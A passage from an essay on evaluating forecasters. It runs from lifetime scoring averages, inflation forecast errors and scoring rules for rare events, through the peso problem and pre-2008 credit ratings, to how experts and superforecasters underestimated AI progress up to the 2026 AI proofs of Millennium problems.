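Suppose B had answered 400 questions, with an average score of 0.15, when the price signal became worthless. After n new questions at 0.27, B's lifetime average is

(400 × 0.15 + n × 0.27) / (400 + n),

which reaches A's 0.21 only when n is 400. At one question a week, that takes almost eight years. Throughout that time, B's published record looks better than A's, although A is now the better forecaster.

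The delay equals the length of the old record multiplied by B's former lead over A and divided by B's present deficit. The lead and the deficit are both 0.06 here, so the delay equals the length of the old record. A long good record is normally a reason for trust, but it also means a later failure takes longer to show in the lifetime average. After 50 new questions, B's lifetime average is still 0.163, but on those 50 questions alone B would trail A about 97% of the time.

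In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi (2019) therefore prefers local measures of accuracy, which cover a short stretch of the record, to overall averages. She also shows that a break in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for its accuracy to change. Similarly, A's score didn't change when the price signal lost its meaning, because A had never used prices. B's score got worse when prices jumped in more countries, although the link between prices and restrictions was the same as before.

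### Inflation forecasts before, during and after 2021–23

Inflation forecasts test these ideas in practice, because central banks and professional forecasters publish them every quarter and prices rose suddenly after the pandemic. Most of these forecasts are single figures, and analysts usually score them by the *root mean squared error*, the square root of the average squared error, which gives the size of a typical miss.

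The Bank of England's typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In August 2021, the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the August 2021 forecast for that quarter.

Professional forecasters in the euro area did no better. Allayioti, Arioli and colleagues, in *A look back at 25 years of the ECB SPF*, review a quarterly survey by the European Central Bank (ECB) that began in 1999. These are the results for forecasts two years ahead:

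| Survey dates | Average inflation | Average forecast | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | 2.07% | 1.83% | +0.24 | 0.89 |
| 2009–2019 | 1.29% | 1.64% | −0.35 | 1.08 |
| 2020–2023 | 6.65% | 1.45% | +5.19 | 5.72 |

A positive error means inflation was higher than the forecast. The average error over the first two periods together was only −0.07, because a decade of forecasts that were too low almost cancelled a decade of forecasts that were too high.

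The panel had also forecast much as A does. Its two-year forecasts were nearly always a little under 2%, close to the ECB's aim. Over the 25 years, their standard deviation was 0.19 points, compared with 1.88 for inflation. This approach was sensible while inflation stayed near that level, and it produced a low average error with hardly any discrimination. When inflation rose, every two-year forecast from 2020 to 2023 was too low.

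A client who ranked forecasters against one another would have seen little sign that their accuracy had fallen. The ECB (2024) found that all major forecasters strongly under-predicted the surge in euro-area inflation and were then surprised by how fast it fell in early 2023. The Bank of England reports that rival forecasts got worse along with its own. The Bank ranked respectably throughout 2015–25, but its inflation forecasts two and three years ahead were no more accurate than those of a simple model that used only past inflation. One year ahead, the model's errors were about 20% larger than the Bank's.

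The ECB's forecasts one quarter ahead got sharply worse from mid-2021 until early 2023, then returned to roughly their pre-pandemic accuracy. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), who examined the ECB's forecasts since 2000, also found that accuracy improved from late 2022.

A long-run average is slow to show such a recovery. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a squared inflation error has no upper limit. In the Bank of England's one-year forecasts, one typical quarter from 2022–25 adds as much squared error as 38 typical quarters from 2015–19. The Bank's average for the whole decade is 2.4 points, which is typical of neither the calm years nor the surge. This average will make a recovered forecaster look bad for at least as long as B's lifetime average hid B's failure.

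### New shocks or a new process

An enormous forecast error doesn't prove that the underlying process has changed. Suppose gas prices rise sixfold and push up inflation exactly as much as the forecaster's model predicted for a rise of that size. The forecaster failed to foresee the rise in gas prices, but the relationship between gas prices and inflation is still the one in the model.

The Bank of England attributes about half of its 8.2-point error to energy prices. *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model* (Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic, 2025) attributes about 70% of a similar error in the euro area to unexpected energy and food prices. These shares depend on the model used to calculate them. The Bank used a model whose treatment of energy it had improved based on the experience of those years. Some of the error it attributes to unexpected energy prices may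 therefore have come from its older model misjudging their effects.

Other parts of the record suggest a change in what the indicators meant for inflation. Under the Bank's usual assumptions, global export prices explain nearly 1 point of the error, but the Bank estimates that they added 2 more because firms passed on their costs faster and more fully than before. Wrong assumptions about oil used to explain about 90% of the ECB's typical error in forecasting energy inflation, but only about 40% after 2019. Its models would have under-predicted energy inflation in 2022 even with perfect knowledge of future oil and gas prices. In a 2023 questionnaire that Allayioti and colleagues describe, many forecasters said that some indicators had become more or less reliable as signals of inflation.

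The surge therefore probably combined very large shocks with a partial change in what the evidence indicated about inflation. The effects of that change lasted longer than those of the shocks. After the peak, inflation fell more slowly than the Bank expected, and news about energy explains little of the error in its two-year forecasts. The Bank suspects that high inflation had fed into wages and back into prices, and it does not rule out a lasting change in how firms and workers set wages and prices.

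### How wide the forecasters' ranges were

A forecaster who can't foresee a shock can still allow for one by giving a wide range. The test of such ranges is their *coverage*, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If each range is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the outcome, coverage should be 90%.

*Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (Liberty Street Economics, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2024) compared the uncertainty that US forecasters stated between 1982 and 2022 with their actual errors. One to two years ahead, squared errors were on average two to four times as large as the forecasters' own probabilities implied. If errors follow a bell curve, the forecasters' 90% ranges would have covered about 76% of outcomes when squared errors were twice as large as implied, and 59% when they were four times as large. Over shorter horizons, the forecasters were if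 anything too cautious. The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger for economic growth than for inflation, where the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the forecasters' ranges were correct.

The forecasters did not widen their ranges much when inflation surged. In the American survey, average uncertainty about next year's inflation did not rise dramatically in 2020–22. In the euro area, according to Allayioti and colleagues, overall uncertainty about the next calendar year rose from about 0.65 points in 2009–19 to about 0.9 since 2020, while the typical error one year ahead rose from 0.81 to 4.43. They conclude that outcomes fall too often in the tails of the stated distributions.

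Forecasters in the American survey seem to have long given ranges that are too narrow. A Berkeley study, summarised in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), found that the survey's participants were 53% confident but right 23% of the time. Not all forecasters do this. The Bank of England publishes its forecasts as fan charts, with shaded bands that widen into the future. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts*, the first evaluation of those charts, found that the bands widened too quickly. Much later, *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) judged the Bank's inflation charts relatively well calibrated and its growth charts less so.

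### Whether the biases stayed the same

If a consultant's forecasts have always been 10 points too low, the buyer can correct new ones by adding 10 points, but only if the bias is stable. The inflation record suggests that she should be careful about assuming it is.

The Bank of England's two-year-ahead forecasts of unemployment were too high by an average of 0.8 points in 2015–19 and 0.5 in 2022–25. A client who had subtracted the old bias from the later forecasts would have reduced the average error, leaving them 0.3 too low. The Bank's forecasts of wage growth were also too high by 0.8 points in the first period, but they were too low by 3.1 in the second, so subtracting the old bias would have increased the error to 3.9. On the European survey, subtracting the previous period's bias would have made the average error larger both times, changing it from −0.35 to −0.59 and then from 5.19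 to 5.54.

Economists disagree about what such shifts mean. Tabor argues in the newsletter *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) that entirely rational forecasters can still make systematic errors, because the economy changes in ways that nobody can foresee or assign probabilities to. He argues that a fixed psychological bias should produce the same pattern of errors in every period, but notes that Sweden's central bank under-predicted inflation by a wide margin in 2021–22 and by a small one in 2025.

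His work with Roman Frydman, described in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, tests this on American inflation forecasts. They compared each change in the average forecast with the error that followed. If forecasters raise their forecast by 1 point and inflation then exceeds the new forecast by another point, they reacted too little, and the slope between the two is 1. The slope was 1.117 in the 1970s, just short of statistical significance, and 0.072 in 1980–2019. The data end in 2021 and include only eight quarters after 2019, too few to show much about the recent surge.

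Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, find that individual professional forecasters revise their forecasts too much, as people who are overconfident in their own information do. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) gives a similar explanation. If this explanation is right, forecasters keep making the same mistake even when the economy changes.

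Some of Tabor's evidence fits this second reading better than he acknowledges. He cites Joshua Stillwagon's study of American forecasts up to 2016, which allowed for breaks and found that individuals overreacted in every period. That looks like a stable bias, even if its size varied. For the average forecast, Stillwagon found significant underreaction only after 1999, whereas Frydman and Tabor found it only in the early 1970s. Both studies reject a constant pattern, but they date the change differently.

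A forecaster's bias can also change sign while the forecaster's habit stays the same. The European panel's average two-year forecast stayed between 1.45% and 1.83% in all three periods, and its errors changed sign because inflation moved from one side of that range to the other. Tabor cites research showing that the ECB's forecasts are too low when inflation is above 1.8%, even with the surge left out of the data. A fixed habit of expecting inflation to return to target too quickly would produce this result, though Tabor takes it as a sign of shifting regimes.

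A fixed mistake in a model can also cause larger forecast errors when conditions change. In *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*, Kanngiesser and Willems find that the Bank's forecasts since 2011 tended to underestimate how much wage growth adds to inflation. Suppose a model assumes that 1 percentage point of extra wage growth adds 0.3 points to inflation, when the true figure is 0.5. If wages grow 1 point faster than usual, the inflation forecast is 0.2 points too low, which is easy to miss. If they grow 5 points faster, it is 1 point too low.

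The stable part of the bias, if there is one, was small compared with the errors during the surge. The ECB under-predicted by between 0.10 and 0.37 points when inflation was above 1.8%. Adding even the larger figure to the European panel's one-year-ahead forecasts would have removed only about an eighth of their average error of 3.04 points in 2020–23. Some of the rest was avoidable. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks explain some of the Bank's failures, but they also blame slow reactions. The Bank's short-term forecasts kept missing in the same direction by growing amounts, and those misses contained enough information to estimate the new trend.

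## Why a record from calm years favours those who ignore rare breaks

The inflation surge eventually lowered the score of every forecaster who missed it. Other breaks are so rare that most records contain none. Until one happens, forecasters who give it no chance score slightly better than those who allow for it, so a client who hires from the top of the ranking will tend to pick people who ignore the risk.

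### Ten calm years

Suppose a coup or a war has a 2% chance each year of closing the exporting country's ports. Every January, one consultant correctly puts the chance at 2% and another puts it at 0%. The chance of ten years without a closure is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

In each calm year, the first consultant's 2% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0004 and the second's 0% forecast gets a perfect 0. After ten calm years, the second consultant has had the better score every year, but this is very weak evidence that 0% is right. Ten calm years were certain if 0% was right and had an 82% chance if 2% was right, so the likelihood ratio in the second consultant's favour is only 1.22. If the rice buyer began by thinking the two equally likely to be right, she should now think it 55% likely that the second is. She would need about 148 calm years for the ratio to reach 20.

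The second consultant's lead would hardly matter on a record that also covers ordinary questions. Saying 70% instead of 60% about an event that then happens improves a forecaster's total Brier score by 0.07, as much as saying 0% instead of 2% through 175 calm years.

The lead is much bigger when measured in money. Suppose a closure would cost the buyer's firm $1 million, and insurance against it costs $10,000 a year. The insurance is well worth buying, because the expected loss without it is $20,000 a year. But a colleague who never insures will be $100,000 ahead after ten calm years, and the firm may well promote him for it.

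A consultant who wants to come first also has a reason to hide a belief in the 2% chance of a break. In *Who has the best probabilities?*, which describes football prediction tournaments, MacKay (2025) warns against giving a prize only to the winner, because this encourages people to misstate their beliefs even under a proper score. In a ten-year contest against an honest rival, a consultant who says 0% wins 82% of the time.

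### Choosing a score for rare events

Suppose the ports close in the eleventh year. For that year, the consultant who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1, and the honest consultant, who said 2%, gets 0.96. Their averages over all eleven years are 0.091 and 0.088, so the honest consultant is now slightly ahead. Under the logarithmic score, the honest consultant's penalty for the year of the closure is 3.9 and the other's is infinite.

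The Brier score can favour forecasters who rule out rare events because, on average, it penalises a forecast by the square of its distance from the true chance. A forecast of 0% is therefore expected to score better than any forecast more than twice the true chance. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a true chance of 0.1%, comparable to the estimate for a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck. Someone who ruled out an earthquake would expect a better Brier score than someone who said 0.3%.

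In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) gives the example of an event with a 10% chance. A forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score on average than one of 25%, although Jewson calls the 0% forecast "a disaster". He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

That goes too far, because the better forecast depends on the price of protection, as it did with the export contracts. If insurance costs 20% of the possible loss, a client who believes the 25% forecast will pay twice what the insurance is worth, so the 0% forecast would have served her better. The logarithmic score suits rare disasters when protection is cheap, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it to clients who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

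MacKay suggests another proper score for events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who states a chance p receives 1 − p every year, plus ln p (a negative number) if the event happens. If the forecaster believes the chance is q, the expected payment is

1 − p + q ln p,

which is highest when p equals q. A consultant who says 2% gives up a fiftieth of the full payment each year and loses 3.9 if the ports close. One who says one in a million gives up almost nothing but would lose 13.8. MacKay would probably forbid a forecast of 0% altogether, under what statisticians call Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to his opponents to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

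Some scores add to the advantage of forecasters who understate rare risks. Earthquake researchers have used a gambling score, in which forecasters in effect bet against one another. Serafini and colleagues compared a correct forecast of 0.1% with one a third as high, over 10,000 cases, by scoring each against a reference forecast of 0.5%. Under the gambling score, the low forecast did clearly better 33% of the time, and the correct one almost never did. The correct forecast did clearly better 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the logarithmic score, but usually neither score showed a clear difference.

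Until the ports close, no proper score can rank the honest consultant first, because in a calm year the lower forecast scores better under all of them. The logarithmic score can discourage consultants from understating the risk only through the prospect of a later penalty. That should deter a consultant who expects to be in business when the break comes, but not one who plans to retire after ten good years.

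### The peso problem

Economists met the same difficulty when they tested the forecasts implied by currency prices. Suppose a government fixes its currency at 10 cents, and there is a 10% chance each year that it will let the currency fall to 5 cents. A fair price today for delivery in a year is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 cents.

In every year that the fixed rate holds, the market's price is half a cent too low. An economist who studied only those years would find a persistent bias, and a forecast of "no change" would look perfect. In the year of the devaluation, the market's price is 4.5 cents too high, which on average offsets nine years of small errors.

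Economists call this a *peso problem*. Obstfeld (1987), in *Peso Problems, Bubbles, and Risk in the Empirical Assessment of Exchange-Rate Behavior*, says that Kenneth Rogoff was probably the first to notice its effect on tests of market efficiency, when he studied Mexican peso futures from before the August 1976 devaluation. Krasker (1980), in *The ‘peso problem’ in testing the efficiency of forward exchange markets*, argued that the standard tests can fail whenever there is a small chance of a large change in the exchange rate. The Philadelphia Fed (2000) writes that this possibility can make markets "look flawed, even if they are not".

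Obstfeld describes the problem as one of small samples. If a US Treasury Secretary says the dollar is too strong, traders may reasonably expect a policy to weaken it. If no policy follows, they will have repeatedly underestimated the dollar. To judge them fairly, an economist would need many such episodes, including some in which the government acted.

But a one-sided run of errors doesn't prove that the market was right either. Between 1975 and 1985, four major currencies tended to move over the next month in the opposite direction to the one implied by their prices for future delivery. Obstfeld gives three leading explanations: the peso problem, speculative bubbles or irrational trading, and investors' demand for payment for bearing risk. Economists had not agreed on which was right.

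A peso problem can explain good returns as well as bad forecasts. In the *carry trade*, an investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates and lends in one with high rates. Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?*, argue that a peso problem explains the trade's large average profits. They think the rare event is bad mainly because investors would lose money when they need it most, rather than because the losses would be enormous.

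### Credit ratings before 2008

For over a century, credit rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch had judged how likely borrowers were to repay their debts. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) lists the default rates that Fitch derived from past data on corporate bonds. Among bonds Fitch considered relatively safe, the rates ranged from 0.02% a year for AAA, the highest rating, to 0.75% for the lowest rating in that group.

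In the years before 2008, the agencies gave the same grades to a newer kind of security. A bank would pool mortgages or other loans and sell claims on the pool, called *tranches*, ranked by priority of payment. The junior tranches took the first losses, so the senior ones looked very safe. A *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO, could pool tranches from earlier deals and divide them again. About 60% of these structured products had AAA ratings, compared with under 1% of corporate bond issues. Fideres, a consultancy, says that a AAA rating on a CDO made from such loan securities in 2006 implied a chance of default below 0.01% over its life.

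At a default rate of 0.01%, investors should have expected one in 10,000 AAA-rated CDO tranches of this type to fail. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 tranches that Merrill Lynch underwrote that year, 27 fell from AAA to "junk". A downgrade isn't a default, but losses on these CDOs eventually came to about two-thirds of the $641 billion issued from 1999 onwards, more than the junior tranches could have absorbed.

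The old record could be accurate and still say very little about the new securities. Coval and colleagues explain why with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. A senior tranche loses money only if both default. If the defaults have a correlation of r, the chance of that is

0.01 + 0.09r,

which is 1% if they are independent, 2.8% if r is 0.2, and 10% if they always default together. Each bond has the same 10% chance in all three cases. An agency could therefore be perfectly calibrated on single bonds without knowing anything about r, and when it rated companies one at a time it didn't need to know. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, traces how the agencies borrowed methods from simpler products to rate these CDOs.

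Calm years also hide the correlation between defaults. Suppose few borrowers default while house prices rise, but a third default if prices fall nationwide, and such a fall has a 2% chance of happening each year. A senior tranche that loses money only when a quarter of borrowers default will look safe while prices rise. Yet its chance of a loss over five years is nearly 10%, almost a thousand times the 0.01% that its rating implied.

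The new securities also magnified small mistakes in estimating risk. Coval and colleagues simulated pools of 100 bonds, each rated just below the grade investors consider safe. With a default correlation of 0.2, 88% of each deal could still earn a AAA rating. But modest errors in the inputs could give a AAA security a substantial chance of default, and dividing the tranches a second time made the errors worse.

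Incentives probably mattered too. In 2006, Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from rating structured products and 32% from rating corporate bonds. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2009), in *MBS ratings and the mortgage credit boom*, studied mortgage deals issued between 2001 and 2007. They found that ratings helped distinguish riskier deals from safer ones, but that calibration slipped as the agencies became more generous over time to deals of similar risk. Competition for fees could explain this, but so could a sincere belief that house prices would keep rising.

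Companies also pay for ratings of their own bonds, so fees alone can't explain why the newer ratings failed so badly. The more basic cause seems to be that the agencies applied an old scale to securities whose safety depended on correlation, and had little evidence about correlation in a national housing slump. The fees gave them a reason not to seek more evidence.

The agencies reply that their ratings only rank securities by risk and do not give probabilities. The study of mortgage deals partly supports them, since the ratings contained useful information about which deals were riskier. But Fitch's own CDO model attached a default rate to every grade, and issuers wanted ratings on the corporate scale so that investors restricted to highly rated bonds could buy the new securities.

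### The forecaster who always predicts disaster

The higher the chance of disaster a forecaster states each year, the weaker their claim to be the honest consultant in the port example after years of false alarms, even though a good record can hide a rare danger. The table shows how forecasters who give the same chance every year fare if the ports stay open for ten years and close in the eleventh.

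| Yearly forecast | Chance of ten calm years if correct | Total Brier score after the closure | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | infinite |
| 2% | 82% | 0.96 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 35% | 0.91 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.8% | 1.39 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.75 | 7.6 |

Ten calm years barely count against someone who said 2%, but they are strong evidence against someone who said 30%. Even after the ports close, the perpetual pessimist at 30% still has a worse record than the consultant at 2%, by both scores. One correct prediction of disaster doesn't make up for ten false alarms at that level of confidence. (The 10% forecaster comes first because a closure after only ten calm years was bad luck, which happened to suit that figure.)

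The two scores rank the pessimist who said 30% and the person who said 0% in opposite orders. The Brier score ranks the pessimist lower, even after the disaster. If insurance costs 1% of the loss, that ranking is wrong for the buyer, because the pessimist would have persuaded her to buy it every year and the other person would not.

Pessimists who never give a figure can later claim they meant a 2% chance a year, so the buyer should give credit only for probabilities written down at the time.

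The objection is still partly right. A consultant who made up the 2% has the same record as one who worked it out, and neither is likely to face a clear test during the buyer's career. The peso problem explains why a calm record shouldn't count much against either consultant, but it doesn't give the buyer a reason to believe them.

### Evidence before the break

The buyer can look for port closures in other countries. If fifty similar countries each have a 2% chance of a closure every year, she should expect about ten closures in a decade. The chance of seeing none is 0.004%, so a decade without any would be strong evidence against the 2% estimate. This works only if the countries are similar and one war doesn't close several countries' ports. It is also much harder to test forecasts of rarer events this way, since 10,000 cases usually weren't enough to tell the earthquake forecasts apart.

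Even if the country she buys from stays calm, she can also ask the consultant for a figure for each country and check their discrimination. A pessimist who gives the same figure for every country in every year has no discrimination, like forecaster A.

Prices can also provide a warning. Coval and colleagues note that structured products offered attractive yields along with their AAA ratings. When one of two securities with the same rating pays more, investors may consider it riskier or just harder to sell, so a high yield is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure the chance of default.

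The most useful evidence is often an explanation that people can partly check before the break. In May 1992, the economist Milton Friedman told a conference in Mexico City that Mexico's exchange rate policy was unsustainable. He had compared Mexican and American inflation and money growth. If prices rise faster in Mexico than in the United States while the exchange rate barely moves, Mexican goods become more expensive abroad. The peso collapsed in December 1994. Friedman had favoured floating exchange rates for decades, which made his warning easy to dismiss as habit, but a sceptic could have checked the inflation figures in 1992.

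## Forecasters with good records and the pace of AI progress

The rice buyer also has to decide how long to hire the consultant for. If language models will soon forecast export bans better than the consultant does, a five-year contract would waste money, so she needs a forecast of AI progress. Since 2022, many of the forecasters with the best records, who are the obvious people to ask, have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

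### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the chances that each group gave to four AI results that occurred:

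| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and the experts 600,000. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts in all six cases, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate technology.

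Superforecasters and experts working within their own fields had nearly identical accuracy across all the settled questions. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

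But individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The rules' success is therefore not good evidence that they would also work best for AI.

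To see whether accuracy on these questions could show whose long-run views to believe, the institute also compared participants' scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was significant. These data therefore don't support accepting the superforecasters' long-run estimates because of their short-run accuracy, or preferring those of the most worried experts. A weak link may still exist, because luck has a large effect on scores from 38 questions and pushes any correlation towards zero.

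More questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts made since late 2024

People who follow AI closely did better at predicting test scores for 2025. Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later compared the median forecasts with the results:

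| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
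| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

During the survey, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered late had to extrapolate much less. The respondents were unusual in that most had come through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts, and half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That half forecast the tests no better than those who expected this later, so, as in the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy didn't favour either view of the long run.

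The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts over three years. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. His forecasts were more optimistic than most of the panel's, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

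Other forecasts were too low by a smaller margin. Most panellists expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the total had passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or national income by now.

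### The mathematical problems of 2026

Forecasters were least accurate on famous unsolved problems. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven of them, the Millennium Prize Problems. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem (Häggström, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026).

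The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, took a little longer. On 12 August, Howlett reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

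These are some of the forecasts people had made:

| When | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Over 1,000 AI researchers | AI solves a problem of this kind in about 2054 (median) |
| Before July 2025 | Metaculus users | 1% that AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 |
| 2025 | LEAP experts | 60% that AI solves one, or helps substantially, by 2040 (median) |
| 2025 | Todd | 7% by December 2027 |
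| Summer 2026 | Top human and AI forecasters | 5% that AI solves one in 2026 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis settled in the 2040s |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis settled in 2035 |

Todd reports the survey of researchers and his own estimate, and Alexander reports the 5%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gives the panel's figure. The 1% comes from clearthis and Caracoa, in *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question on the forecasting site. The forecast scored well because no AI had solved one of the problems by July 2025.

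The forecasts for 2026 look more reasonable when compared with the base rate. One problem solved in 26 years is about 4% a year, so 5% is roughly what a careful forecaster would say after a small adjustment for AI. The panel's 60% by 2040 implies about 6% a year, assuming a constant yearly chance, even though its question also counted substantial help. The Navier–Stokes result could have been an unlikely event that the forecasters were right to put at 5%.

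That defence doesn't work as well for the Riemann hypothesis. By mid-November, forecasters had seen AI solve one Millennium problem and hundreds of other open problems, yet the Metaculus forecast was still 2035. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that many users don't update their forecasts, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. He also describes a test in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its estimate didn't account for the possibility that someone was asking because the proof already existed.

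Within about a week of the proof, the chance on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP is the Millennium problem of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail there. If the cause is a change of regime, forecasters should have been accurate until progress sped up and underestimated it afterwards. Some of the record fits this explanation. In 2016, 352 AI researchers forecast when AI would reach 32 milestones. Looking back after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had got the pace "just right". Todd says progress sped up after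 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

But a change of pace after 2024 can't explain why forecasts were already too low in 2022. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters expected spending on AI training to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%.

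A better explanation for the 2022 forecasts is that superforecasters started from the wrong *reference class*, or set of similar past cases. Most technologies change slowly. If superforecasters treated AI as an ordinary technology, they should have predicted progress that was too slow from the beginning, and slower than people who knew the field predicted. They should also have been less wrong than those people about technologies that did develop slowly. The tournament's results fit all of this. Todd describes making a related mistake. When a test score is rising from a low level by a steady multiple, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equivalent to going from 10% to 12%.

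The right reference class is much easier to name afterwards. In 2022, someone could have argued that machines for capturing carbon dioxide belonged with the fast technologies, but the experts' median forecast for them turned out to be 60 times too high. A forecaster who expected rapid progress everywhere would have fixed the errors on AI but made those on climate worse.

Counting misses also exaggerates the evidence, because one mistake can cause misses on several related questions. In Hadshar's figures, the superforecasters' ranges include spending growth of 10% a year and better methods that make each dollar's worth of computing 1.4 times as effective every year. Together, these would multiply effective computing by less than 4 over three years. Epoch's ranges include spending growth of 60% and a factor of 2.5, which would multiply it by more than 60. Anyone who started from the low figures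 would probably underestimate AI progress in mathematics, reading and general knowledge all at once.

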